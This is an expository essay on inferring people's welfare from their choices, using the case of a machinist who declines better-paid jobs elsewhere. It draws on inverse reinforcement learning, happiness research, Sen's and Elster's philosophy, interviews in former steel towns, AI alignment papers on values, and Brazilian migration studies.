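Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a solution based on entropy. The developer lists features of behaviour, such as dollars earned, years spent in the home town and number of moves, and totals each one across the people in the data. Many patterns of behaviour would produce those totals. The method picks the most random of them, to avoid assuming anything the data don't require. To find that pattern, the algorithm starts with a guess at how much each feature is worth, works out how people with those values would behave, and compares the predicted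 totals with the real ones. It then raises the value of any feature that people accumulate more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals match.

The resulting choice probabilities follow the logit formula, and the value of each situation follows the same equation for V as in the economists' model. Rawat and Rust describe the two approaches as nearly isomorphic, meaning a researcher can translate one into the other almost term by term. An economist would look for the values that make the observed choices most probable, which is the same as matching the totals. Given enough data on machinists who had received raises of $12,000 and $24,000, both methods would find that $1,000 is worth 0.1 units and staying is worth 4.68.

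The two methods would also fail together, because they share their main assumptions. Both treat people as maximising expected reward over time, usually with a discount factor that the researcher sets in advance. Applications of both usually assume that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of each action. Both also assume, for convenience, that the random part is independent across options and periods. If the machinist stays because she overestimates city rents, either method will attribute her choice to a love of home. Even when every assumption holds, many reward functions can fit the same choices, as a later section discusses.

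Economists and AI developers mostly use the result for different purposes. Rawat writes that economists aim to understand the world, while reinforcement learning researchers aim to act in it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A traveller who dislikes a route can choose another the next day, but a move away from one's home town is much harder to reverse, so a developer can't count on users to correct bad advice to leave.

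Researchers have also used the combined method where poverty and drought limit people's choices. In *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences*, Ermon and colleagues (2015) studied herders in Ethiopia, who move their animals in search of water and pasture. Governments that plan wells or grazing rules need to know which resources the herders value, but they often lack this information. Ermon and colleagues inferred these preferences from three years of the herders' movements and from satellite and survey data. They proved that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of the economists' dynamic model, and developed a faster way to fit that model to large datasets. Their model predicted the herders' movements considerably better than the alternatives they tested.

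The aim was to simulate how herders would respond to changes in the climate, the water supply or the rules of access. Accurate predictions are good evidence that the model suits that use, but weaker evidence about welfare. A herder who keeps his animals near a poor well may prefer the place, or he may have no safe way past a neighbouring group's land. Unless the model includes the danger, it will treat both cases as a preference for the well. A similar problem arises with animals. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to the autumn journeys of 79 white storks, and its reward function includes a preference for remaining in the same area. That term describes the birds' behaviour simply, but few people would take it as a measure of how much a stork likes a field.

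The two fields also interpret the random part differently, so the same formula can lead to opposite advice. In economists' models, it stands for reasons that the person knows and the observer doesn't. In maximum-entropy methods, it amounts to a liking for unpredictable behaviour itself, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify as a description of people. An early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treats it as error. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay have shown that the logit formula also follows if learning about options takes effort and people sensibly stop before they know everything.

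If the model's random part represents private reasons, the 3% of machinists who accepted the raise were right to go, and the other 97% were right to stay. If it represents error, the model implies that staying was better for everyone in the group, and a system built to help them would have advised the 3% against leaving.

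## The well-being view: judging a choice by how life goes afterwards

One way to find out whether the 3% were right to leave is to ask them, a few years later, how they are doing. On the well-being view, a choice is good or bad depending on how the person's life goes for her afterwards, and the choice itself is only her forecast of that. If the machinist would have been happier in the city, she chose badly, no matter how sure she was or how many offers she refused.

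People who hold this view disagree about what to measure. Some measure how life feels from moment to moment, and others measure how satisfied a person is with her life as a whole. Researchers call both subjective well-being and study them by asking people to report their own. An AI system could learn from these reports that a choice was a mistake, which is very hard to learn from choices alone.

But the machinist can report only how staying went. To judge how moving would have gone, an observer has to rely on other people who moved. A later section covers studies in which chance decided who moved, such as a migration lottery in Tonga.

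### Decision utility and experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings that economists and psychologists have given the word "utility". Decision utility is the weight someone gives an outcome when choosing. The $46,800 that staying was worth to the machinists in the earlier example measures this. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in the eighteenth century.

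In the simplest version, the experienced utility of a period is the sum of how each part of it feels. Suppose the machinist would rate life in the city 4 out of 10 in her first year, while she knows nobody, and 7 in each of the next nine. The total is 67. Ten years at home at a steady 6 total 60, so moving would be better for her. But if she imagines the whole decade in the city feeling like the first year, she forecasts a total of 40 and stays home.

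Memory is a poor guide to these totals. In one experiment, Kahneman and three colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. About two thirds chose to repeat the longer trial, although it added milder pain to all the pain of the shorter one. The milder ending seems to have improved the memory. Likewise, a machinist whose year away ended with a miserable month may remember the whole year as worse than it was.

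In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) describe two problems with forecasts. People underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time (the focusing illusion). David Schkade and Kahneman found an example of this illusion in the 1990s among students in California and the Midwest. The two groups were equally satisfied with their lives, but both expected Californians to be more satisfied, apparently because the question made them think about the weather.

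These errors could lead the machinist to stay because she overestimates how long she would miss the town, or to leave because she overestimates how long she would enjoy the raise. So the fact that people forecast badly isn't enough for an AI system to improve on her choice.

### Choosing against one's own forecast

People may choose an option that makes them less happy because they forecast badly, or because they knowingly give up some happiness for other things. To separate these explanations, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, described pairs of options and asked people which one they would choose and which one they expected to make them happier. Both answers rest on the same beliefs, so a bad forecast can't explain a difference between them.

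The 2,699 respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults reached by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. The survey covered 13 scenarios, and some versions asked about life satisfaction instead of happiness. On average, respondents' choices matched the option they expected to give them greater well-being 83% of the time.

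One of Benjamin and colleagues' scenarios is close to the machinist's decision. An employer is moving the respondent to one of two cities. She would earn 20% less than now in the first, where many of her friends live, and 10% more in the second, where she knows nobody. For someone who now earns $50,000, the salaries would be $40,000 and $55,000.

Of the 422 Denver patients who answered both questions, 64% expected to be better off among friends, but only 52% would have chosen to live among them. Among patients who chose the money, 29% expected that choice to be worse for their own well-being, compared with 4% of those who chose their friends. If real decisions follow this pattern, a worker who turns down higher pay to stay near people she loves is probably doing what she expects to make her happier, and a worker who accepts it is less likely to be. The scenario makes everyone move, though,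 so it leaves out attachment to a particular town.

The same tilt towards money appeared in all seven scenarios in which one option paid more or cost less. In the telephone survey, 7% of adults would have taken a $140,000 job with six hours' sleep a night while expecting to be happier on $80,000 with seven and a half hours. Only 1% would have taken the lower-paid job while expecting to be happier in the higher-paid one.

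Cornell students also rated how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status each helped predict them too. Students most often chose against their expected happiness in decisions they considered important. When the choice was between an interesting summer internship and a boring one that would help them get a job, 35% expected to be happier in the interesting one but would have taken the boring one. When the choice was between a free slice of apple and a free slice of orange, only 5% of answers showed a conflict between choice and expected happiness.

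These choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may encourage her to give different answers. When Benjamin and colleagues asked each person only one of the questions, the average gap between choice and expected well-being shrank from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points, so about two-thirds of it remained.

### How medical students ranked their next job

The same four economists then studied a decision with real stakes. Graduating American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to do their residency, a training period of three to seven years, and a computer matches them to places. Because of how the matching works, students have almost no reason to misstate what they want. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin and colleagues (2014) surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools, typically 11 days after they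 had submitted their rankings and before they knew the result.

Each student rated her top four programmes from 1 to 100 on nine features. One was location, which the question defined to include access to family and friends. For each programme, she also predicted how happy she would feel on a typical day, how satisfied she would be with her life, and where she would stand on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

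From these answers the economists estimated how much weight each feature carried in the students' choices and in each kind of predicted well-being. In the table, 1.0 is the average weight across the nine features:

| Feature of the residency | Choice | Daily happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Desirable for partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
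| Future career | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Location | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Across all nine features, the median error from using well-being in place of choice to infer trade-offs was 63% for the ladder, 73% for life satisfaction and 99% for daily happiness. For example, students were willing to give up about 15 points of location for 10 points of desirability to their partner, but the trade-off inferred from life satisfaction would have been about 4 points.

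A defender of the well-being view could reply that students accept some unhappy years in residency for happier ones later. To test this, the survey also had students forecast their happiness in the first ten years of their careers, in the remaining years before retirement, and in retirement itself. Combining those forecasts with happiness during the residency still left a median error of 87%.

Forecasting errors don't seem to rescue the view either. Students' choices would match their experienced happiness only if their mistakes in predicting happiness cancelled out their deliberate departures from those predictions. The limited evidence suggests that the mistakes widen the gap instead. In the residency study, social life counted for less in students' choices than in their predicted happiness. Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues studied students assigned housing by lottery and found that social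 life mattered even more for experienced happiness than for predicted happiness.

Even so, predicted well-being was a fairly good guide to which of two programmes a student preferred. When she placed one programme higher than another on the ladder, she also ranked it higher 80% of the time. Many pairs are easy because a programme that is better in one respect is often better in others, so the exact weight given to each respect hardly matters unless a person has to give up one good thing to get another, as the machinist does.

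Only about 18% of the students who received the survey completed it, and future doctors aren't typical of people in general. The study also can't estimate how much money location is worth to them, because a doctor's income depends mainly on her specialty, which she has usually chosen already.

### Unhappy cities

Differences between American cities suggest that people may make similar trade-offs when choosing where to live. In *Unhappy Cities*, Glaeser, Gottlieb and Ziv (2016) found that reported well-being differs persistently between metropolitan areas and is lower in declining ones. Limited historical data suggest that residents of these declining cities were already unhappy when the cities were prosperous, so decline may not explain their unhappiness.

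Newcomers to these cities appear to be as unhappy as long-term residents, which counts against another possible explanation, that cheerful people leave and unhappy ones stay behind. Glaeser and colleagues conclude that people value other things besides happiness and may accept less happiness in exchange for them. High factory wages could have compensated residents when these cities were rich, and cheap housing could compensate them now. In a statement that UBC News (2014) published with an earlier version of the work, Gottlieb advised that policy-makers "should not consider an increase in reported happiness as an overriding objective".

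The city data alone can't establish this, because newcomers might have misjudged what living there would be like, or unhappy people might be drawn to cheap housing. The two surveys make the conclusion more plausible, because people in them chose against their own forecasts.

City averages are also a poor basis for advice to one person. In *Urban regrets*, Okulicz-Kozaryn (2024) found that Americans in metropolitan areas were less satisfied with their lives than people elsewhere. The gap was about half as large as the one between people in fair health and people in poor health. City dwellers were especially unlikely to agree that they would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over. An AI system that ranked places by average satisfaction would therefore steer the machinist away from both a declining town and the city that wants to hire her.

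### Why neither choice nor happiness is the whole of welfare

If happiness were all that mattered, a student who takes the more prestigious residency while expecting to be less happy there would be making a mistake by definition. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about any choices they had made against their expected happiness, only 7% called them mistakes. Many explained that they had put their family's happiness or a long-term goal ahead of their own happiness.

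But 23% thought they would regret such choices, which is a problem for anyone who treats choice as the whole of welfare. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has found similar gaps and interprets them as errors. He thinks that when people choose, they focus too much on things they can count, such as salary, and too little on how they will feel. The surveys can't settle this disagreement because it is partly about what welfare is, and Benjamin and colleagues take no side.

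Choices can also mislead when people care about the act of choosing. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, who splits a sum of money equally because she would feel responsible for keeping it all. She would prefer that somebody else decide to give her everything. The machinist could be in a similar position if she would feel guilty about choosing to leave her mother but relieved if her employer transferred her. The paper proposes using people's reports to describe the state of mind each outcome produces, and their choices to show which states they prefer.

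### Problems with the measures

How a person rates her life depends on what she compares it with. After twenty years in a declining town, the machinist might rate her life an 8 because her neighbours are worse off. In the city she might have a better life but rate it a 6 because her new colleagues own bigger houses. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking her to compare two lives directly, as the 2012 survey did. They can also ask about feelings instead of judgements, as in the day reconstruction method, which Kahneman and Sugden consider. People divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each. That should reduce the influence of changing standards, but it doesn't measure whether she thinks her life is worthwhile.

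People also use the same scale differently. Following one person over time removes fixed differences between people, and the residency study went further by using only the order in which each student rated her own programmes. The problem is harder to avoid when comparing places. Suppose everyone in a town answers "pretty happy", while half of a city answers "very happy" and half "not too happy". Which place is happier on average depends on the size of the steps between answers, which the survey doesn't measure. The places tie if the steps are equal, but the city is happier if the step up to "very happy" is larger, and the town is happier if it is smaller.

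Different measures can also lead to different advice. In the residency study, location had about three times as much weight in life satisfaction as in daily happiness, so the machinist's attachment to her town might look minor to a system that tracked her mood and substantial to one that asked about her life as a whole. In both surveys, questions about life as a whole came closer to matching people's choices than questions about feelings did, but that is a reason to prefer them only if choice is the right standard. Combining all three measures in an index helped little. Its median error was 58%, compared with 63% for the ladder alone, and the economists had to use the students' choices to set its weights.

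These problems matter most when researchers use well-being to put a price on something. Suppose a worker's life satisfaction rises by 0.3 points if she lives near her mother and by 0.1 points if she earns an extra $10,000 a year. The standard calculation values living near her mother at $30,000 a year. But people give money more weight when they choose than when they predict their happiness. If they give it twice as much weight, the value implied by choice is only $15,000. The residency study suggests that $30,000 could instead be too low, because a partner's interests had less than a third as much weight in life satisfaction as in choice, and the same may be true of a mother's. Nobody has measured either error for workers like the machinist, so a developer could not correct the $30,000 with any confidence.

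## The reasons view: duty, identity and preferences shaped by hardship

Many of the Cornell students could explain why they had chosen an option they expected to make them less happy. On the reasons view, an observer needs such an explanation before drawing any conclusion about the chooser's welfare. The machinist may have refused because staying is good for her, because she is making a sacrifice for her mother, or because she has stopped wanting things she never expected to get. She makes the same choice in each case, and her happiness might be the same too.

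### Sympathy and commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objects to the way economists define self-interest. If utility is just a measure of the preferences a person's choices reveal, anyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility by definition, even if she is what Sen calls "a raving altruist".

Sen distinguishes two ways concern for others can affect a choice. In sympathy, another person's situation changes how well off you are. In commitment, you act for some reason other than your own welfare, often expecting to end up worse off. For example, you feel sympathy if hearing about torture makes you sick, and you show commitment if hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to help stop it.

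Suppose the machinist would rate her life 6 out of 10 at home and, leaving her mother aside, 7 in the city. If she acts from sympathy, worrying about her mother would bring the 7 down to 5, so staying is better for her. If she acts from commitment, the city would still be a 7, and she stays because she believes she owes it to her mother. She refuses the $12,000 either way. If she acts from sympathy, the refusal shows that staying is worth at least that much to her, but if she acts from commitment, it shows only that she would give up at least that much to do her duty, and she is worse off for staying. Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

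People with these two motives also need different help. A sympathetic daughter might happily take the job once her mother had a good carer and sounded cheerful on the phone. A committed daughter would ask whether hiring a carer met her obligation. If she believes a daughter should do the work herself, the quality of the carer won't affect her decision.

An economist could reply that duty is just another source of utility. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton took roughly this approach to identity. In their model, people lose utility when they break the norms of a group they identify with, so a woman who sees herself as a good daughter would lose utility by leaving because she would think less of herself. Sen instead proposes that people rank their own preferences. Someone who likes lamb may wish she preferred vegetarian food, and may therefore order the vegetarian dish. Likewise, the machinist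 may want to leave but be ashamed of it, or want to stay but wish she were more adventurous. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post, compares the two approaches and finds Sen's more satisfactory.

The approaches can predict the same behaviour but imply different things about welfare. Suppose the machinist refuses $62,000 but accepts $90,000. In a model like Akerlof and Kranton's, the higher pay makes up for the damage to her self-image, so she is at least as well off as before. Sen's account allows that she now lives very comfortably but believes she did wrong. No record of her choices could show which is true. Sen accepted this and thought evidence of commitment had to come partly from introspection and discussion.

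### When a choice is evidence of welfare

The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes a position between Sen's and the revealed-preference view. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, because preferences can be unselfish or rest on false beliefs. But they still treat preferences as evidence of welfare, much as a doctor treats a fever as evidence of infection.

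Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out three conditions under which a person's preferences are good evidence of her welfare. She must have true beliefs about her options, be a competent judge of what is good for her, and choose with her own good in mind. The machinist fails the first condition if she thinks city rents are twice what they are, the second if she greatly overestimates how long she would be lonely, and the third if she stays out of duty, however well informed she is.

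Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare. This seems too hasty in the case of a machinist who refuses higher pay out of duty to her mother. An agency that cared only about her welfare would have no reason to help her stay, but how she treats her mother is still her decision. Hausman mentions freedom and rights as separate considerations, and the case for respecting her refusal would have to rest on those.

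To check the conditions, an observer needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch replies that platitudes can support other measures just as well. If they justify trusting people's choices about where to live, they may also justify trusting life-satisfaction surveys or life expectancy, and they give no way to choose between these measures when they disagree. The machinist's case gives this reply some support, because she might refuse the city job and still rate life in the city higher on a ladder from worst to best. But knowing her reason would help an observer decide which to trust. If she says she is staying for her mother's sake, that would explain the conflict, and the ladder is probably the better guide to her own welfare.

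Other philosophers reject Hausman's starting point. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that welfare consists in satisfying a person's informed preferences. On a simple version of that theory, a machinist who knew all the facts and still preferred to stay would be better off staying, whatever her reason. But then she could never knowingly sacrifice her own welfare, unless the theory excludes preferences based on duty. To exclude those, an observer again has to know her reasons.

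### Adapting to poor options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options. If the machinist once wanted to live in the city but gave up hope of affording it and gradually stopped wanting it, her contentment is a weak reason to think she is better off at home.

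Elster did not count every adjustment as adaptive in this sense. A Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want less controls the process, whereas the fox changes its mind without noticing. He also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who tries city life and finds she hates it has learned something, and her preference will probably last even if the city becomes cheaper. A preference that arose because the city was out of reach may disappear once moving there becomes possible.

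Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), applied the idea to severe poverty. She described women in a dry region of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but who apparently didn't see their condition as something to protest about until a government programme encouraged them to. A survey of their preferences would have greatly understated what they lacked. Nussbaum also thought Elster's account was too broad, because giving up unrealistic hopes, such as a child's hope of becoming a great opera singer, is a normal and harmless part of growing up.

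Nussbaum's answer was a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including health, bodily safety and control over one's surroundings. If people have come to accept lacking one of these, that is no reason not to provide it. But she didn't want anyone to be forced to use a capability, so a person with plenty of food remains free to fast. The list works well for hunger and violence, but it helps less in choosing between two American cities, unless one lacks something basic, such as a hospital or any work.

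### A test for adaptation

Elster's distinctions suggest some questions that an adviser could ask without first deciding where the machinist ought to live.

One test is whether she would still refuse if the obstacles disappeared. If she suddenly became interested once she had a fair offer for her house, good care for her mother, and both employers' agreement to a three-month trial with a guaranteed return, her earlier lack of interest was probably resignation. How she describes the city job is also evidence. If she insists that nobody in the city is happy, she may be disparaging the job because she thinks she can't have it. She isn't doing that if she says the job is better and she would enjoy the work, but her life is here. It also matters when the preference began. If she already wanted to stay when the local factories were hiring and she could easily have left, she didn't acquire the wish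 by adjusting to their closure.

None of these answers is decisive. Three months may be too short to undo twenty years of low expectations, and people criticize other places out of ordinary loyalty to their own. The machinist might also welcome a trial because she is curious. An adviser should want several answers that support the same conclusion before calling her preference adaptive. She has had three firm offers. Unless the house or her mother's care made them impossible to accept, she could have moved to the city, which counts against adaptation from the start.

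A serious objection to this view is that outsiders will call any preference they dislike adaptive. An adviser who finds small towns dull could see resignation in every stayer and treat a stayer's denial as further proof. One safeguard is to write down beforehand which answers would count as considered attachment. If no answer could count, the adviser isn't testing anything. Another safeguard is to ask people who leave the same questions. An engineer who moved away at 22, can't find work in her home town and now says she never liked it may also be adapting her preferences to her circumstances.

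The safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it, since somebody still has to interpret the answers. So it matters what an adviser does after concluding that a preference is adaptive. Following Nussbaum, the adviser should make the missing option available and then let the person decide. If the adviser is wrong about the preference, the person can ignore the new option.

### Staying after the steel mills closed

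The sociologist Amanda McMillan Lequieu asked people why they stayed in two places that had lost their main industry: southeast Chicago, which once had eight steel mills, and an iron-mining county in Wisconsin. She did 120 interviews, and 70% of the people she spoke to had lived through both the boom and the bust, according to Drexel University's *When Jobs Left Town, Some People Stayed* (2024). In her dissertation, *In a rusted place* (2019), she conservatively estimates that at least 30% of the former workers, their families and their neighbours still lived in the two communities.

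*Why people stay after local economies collapse* (2024), an article drawing on McMillan Lequieu's book *Who We Are Is Where We Are*, describes a couple she calls Simonetta and Christopher. Christopher had a high school diploma and earned three times the minimum wage at U.S. Steel. In 1980 the couple made a down payment on a row house within walking distance of their parents. A nearby mill had just closed and prices had fallen by 9%, so the house looked like a bargain. Then the other mills closed. When McMillan Lequieu asked why they had stayed, Christopher answered, "We had the building."

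She calls home ownership both a trap and a way to stay. Families couldn't sell for enough to start again elsewhere, but those who owned their houses outright could get by on odd jobs and long commutes. Both effects follow from the same collapse in prices. By 2015, nearly half the houses sold in South Deering, the neighbourhood beside the first mill to close, went for less than $20,000. Suppose such a house saves its owner $7,000 a year in rent. If the owner sold it for $20,000 and invested the money at 5%, they would have $1,000 a year towards rent in another city, so the house is worth far more to them to live in than to sell.

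In the dissertation, residents often gave several reasons at once. Paul, who became a janitor in a local park building, said he had nowhere to go and had paid for the house, then that he didn't want to leave a neighbourhood he knew. Jamie, from a Polish family, loved the people and the memories but also asked who would want another mortgage. He called himself "a lifer" and had already paid for his cemetery plot. Christopher seemed to feel an obligation to the place itself, since he told McMillan Lequieu that people destroy neighbourhoods by leaving. A developer who needed one reason for each refusal would have to discard most of these.

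The test for adaptation gives different results for different people. Jamie freely called the area smelly and the mills awful, so he wasn't pretending that its faults were virtues. Richard and Phyllis are harder to classify. They wanted to leave in the 1980s, when they were raising children and paying off their house, so they clearly hadn't adapted then. They stayed another fifteen years after paying off the mortgage. When Richard retired, they moved to a quiet suburb an hour away, but they often complained about it and regularly went back to see old friends. They may have grown attached to the neighbourhood while they were stuck there. But Richard also had a steady job at a downtown post office, which was a good reason to stay even if their feelings about the neighbourhood hadn't changed.

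McMillan Lequieu found that long-term residents were eager to present staying as a choice, but she is cautious about believing them. Some may have decided to stay, while others may have had little alternative and only later come to see staying as a decision. She also argues that the story people tell about staying affects what they do next. Jamie, for example, saw himself as a lifer, had voted in every election since 1975 and meant to keep fighting for the area.

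Her interviews are good evidence of the kinds of reasons people have, but not of how common each one is. She found her first contacts partly through local historical societies and a group of retired steelworkers, who are probably more attached to the place than most. People who left soon after the closures or have died are largely missing. Within a decade of the Wisconsin Steel closure in Chicago, 800 of its 3,400 former workers had died, many after struggles with alcoholism and other problems, according to an MIT News article on Christine Walley's book *Exit Zero*. We can't tell from the survivors' pride in having made it through how staying turned out for everyone who stayed.

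### What the view asks of AI systems

An AI system built on the reasons view would have to learn why people choose as well as what they choose. The main objection is that reasons are harder to verify than choices. Refusing $12,000 costs the machinist something, but she gives up nothing by saying "it's my mother", and like Paul she may have several reasons and be unsure which matters most. Interpreting reasons also gives the designer more discretion. An agency that wanted to move people out could read her answers as resignation, while a local employer who wanted cheap labour could read them as devotion to the town. Three papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values or intentions, address this objection in different ways. The papers are not independent, since Iason Gabriel and Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the first two, also co-wrote the third.

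Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) compares possible targets for an AI system, including a person's instructions, revealed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel points out that people sometimes prefer things that harm them or want to control how others live, and that their choices reveal little about situations they have rarely faced. Few people get many firm offers to leave home, so years of a user's clicks on a job site may reveal almost nothing about how she would weigh one. Choices have these weaknesses as evidence even if reasons are hard to verify. Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different values could accept as fair. Such principles would limit a designer's discretion over general rules, but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether the machinist's talk of duty is sincere.

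In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a single utility number can misrepresent the result. Suppose the machinist can't decide between staying and a $62,000 job in the city, and raising the pay to $63,000 doesn't help. If a model gave each option one number, her indecision could only mean that staying and the $62,000 job were exactly equal, so the extra $1,000 would make the city job better. If she still can't choose, she may see her mother and her pay as things she can't measure on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that allow for options people can't rank, and they would reserve reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to make the trade-off. Those tasks probably include ranking job listings by pay and commute, but not advising someone to leave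 her mother.

They would replace preference matching in a general assistant with standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. This answers the worry about verification fairly well. A human careers adviser doesn't have to prove that a client's reasons are sincere before giving honest information and respecting her decision, and an AI system could do the same. The worry about discretion is harder to answer because the stakeholders disagree. Employers in the city, officials in the declining town and the machinist's mother would write different standards for a good adviser, and the most powerful might prevail.

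*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards recording reasons. It proposes "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from passing impulses and social pressure, and would represent how one value supports another. A utility function can record that someone puts her health first, but has no natural place for her reason, such as wanting to be there for her children. A thick model of the machinist might record that she stays to care for her mother, and that she does so because she thinks family members owe each other that. An AI system using the model would then have some basis for advising her if her mother moved or died. Edelman and colleagues admit that such models are "still mostly theoretical" and that few working examples exist.

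They answer the complaint about discretion by pointing out that nobody can ask a person about every possible pair of options. Anyone who elicits preferences must choose a few comparisons to offer, and that choice already depends on a theory of what people value. For example, asking about pay and rent but never about parents limits what a survey can find before anyone responds. This is a strong argument against treating choice data as neutral, but it doesn't show that the two methods leave designers equally free. Anyone with the data can check whether a choice model correctly predicts the next refusal, while there is no equally simple way to check whether a designer has correctly labelled something a value.

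Edelman and colleagues want their models to distinguish legitimate values, such as love, responsibility and community, from mere tastes and fads. They say this needn't impose any particular idea of a good life. But when a man gives up pay to stay with his bowling team, a designer could label his reason as either community or taste, and it would count for much more as community. The man could correct the label himself if the system showed it to him. An outside auditor could also test what the label implies, for example about whether he would still stay if the team broke up but his friends remained. Such checks would make it harder for a designer to invent reasons for him, though he could still be mistaken about his own.

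## Whether people stay by choice or because something stops them

People can be wrong about why they stay, but an outsider can often check whether anything was stopping them from leaving. For example, an outsider could find out whether a bank offered the machinist a mortgage in the city. If none did, she might be grateful for help to leave.

### Four obstacles

A worker may stay because she doesn't know what jobs elsewhere pay, has no offer, can't afford to move, or fears losing the money she spends on moving if the new job doesn't last. In each case the records show only that she stayed, so researchers have to look at what people do when one of these obstacles shrinks.

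If people lack information, they should respond to large, well-known differences in pay but not to smaller ones, and learning the true figures should change where some of them go. If they lack offers, moves should be rare, but those who do get an offer should accept it for an ordinary raise. If they lack cash, a small loan should enable some of them to leave, mostly the poorest. Fear of risk is hard to distinguish from lack of cash, because a loan that is forgiven if the trip fails helps with both. But people who were afraid and then found work should be willing to go again without a loan.

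We would expect someone who stays out of attachment to refuse even when she has the facts, a firm offer, the money to move and some protection if things go wrong. But attachment can also create what look like obstacles. A woman who would never leave her town has no reason to look up rents in the city, so the fact that she doesn't know them doesn't show that a lack of information is keeping her there. Ransom suggests that people may stop thinking about moving once they have settled somewhere they like.

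The obstacles could reduce migration even if people had no attachment to where they live. In *Testing Classic Theories of Migration in the Lab*, Batista and McKenzie had potential migrants choose between destinations for real money. Participants chose to migrate much more often when only income mattered than under more realistic conditions with moving costs, limited cash, risk and incomplete information. Attachment to home can't explain the difference, because no one in the experiment was actually leaving home.

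### What Brazilian workers know about pay elsewhere

Researchers can usually see where workers went and what jobs there paid, but not what the workers believed beforehand. Most migration models therefore assume that everyone knew the wages, or at least that people in the same line of work knew the same things. If workers actually stayed because they hadn't heard of a pay gap, researchers using these models will underestimate how much they care about pay.

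In *Measuring Information Frictions in Migration Decisions*, Porcher, Morales and Fujiwara (2025) found a way to avoid assuming what each worker knew. They sampled a million workers a year from Brazilian records of formal jobs from 2002 to 2011. All the workers were white men aged 25 to 64 who had finished high school and worked steadily in formal jobs. They were spread across 1,000 labour markets, one for each combination of 50 regions and 20 industries.

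The method uses moment inequalities. An ordinary estimate is the single value that best fits the data under a complete set of assumptions. Moment inequalities require fewer assumptions but only rule values out, so the estimate is whatever values remain, usually a range.

Suppose workers choose between cities A and B. In the logit formula, the odds of choosing A depend on the pay gap a worker expects, which the researcher can't see. But if workers' forecasts are right on average, their errors cancel out over a large group, and the researcher would like to use the actual gap instead. The trouble is that the formula contains an exponential curve, which magnifies errors in one direction more than in the other. Porcher and colleagues therefore replace the curve with a straight line that touches it at one point. On a straight line the errors do cancel. Because the curve never dips below the line,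 the equation becomes an inequality:

r × exp(−α × G_A) ≤ exp(K) ≤ r × exp(−α × G_B)

Here r is the number of workers who chose A divided by the number who chose B, and α is the wage sensitivity. K is how much better A is than B apart from pay. G_A is the average amount by which A really paid more than B in the trades of the workers who chose A, and G_B is the same average for those who chose B. (Both are in logarithms, so 0.10 means about 10%.)

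The inequality works because people who chose A had, on average, heard better news about pay there than people who chose B. Suppose equal numbers chose each city and α is 1.5. A paid 10% more than B for those who chose A, and would have paid 4% more for those who chose B. The researcher can then conclude, without knowing what any worker believed, that K must lie between −0.15 and −0.06. Dividing by 1.5 shows that, apart from pay, A is worth less than B by between 4% and 10% of a worker's wages.

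To estimate α itself, Porcher and colleagues compared workers from the same region in different industries. Suppose city A pays machinists especially well and city B pays nurses especially well. Both groups face the same weather, rents and distance from home in each city, so if machinists tend to go to A and nurses to B, pay is the likely reason. The strength of that tendency puts upper and lower limits on α.

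The method also tests what workers know. The researcher has to assume that every worker knows some fact, and if some workers don't know it, there may be no value of α that satisfies all the inequalities. Porcher and colleagues first assumed that every worker could tell whether pay in a market had been above or below the median the year before, which put α between 0.24 and 2.44. Assuming that every worker could place each market in the right quarter of the pay distribution narrowed the range to between 1.21 and 1.83. When they assumed that workers could sort markets into eight or more groups, no value of α satisfied the inequalities, so not all workers can sort all markets more finely than into quarters.

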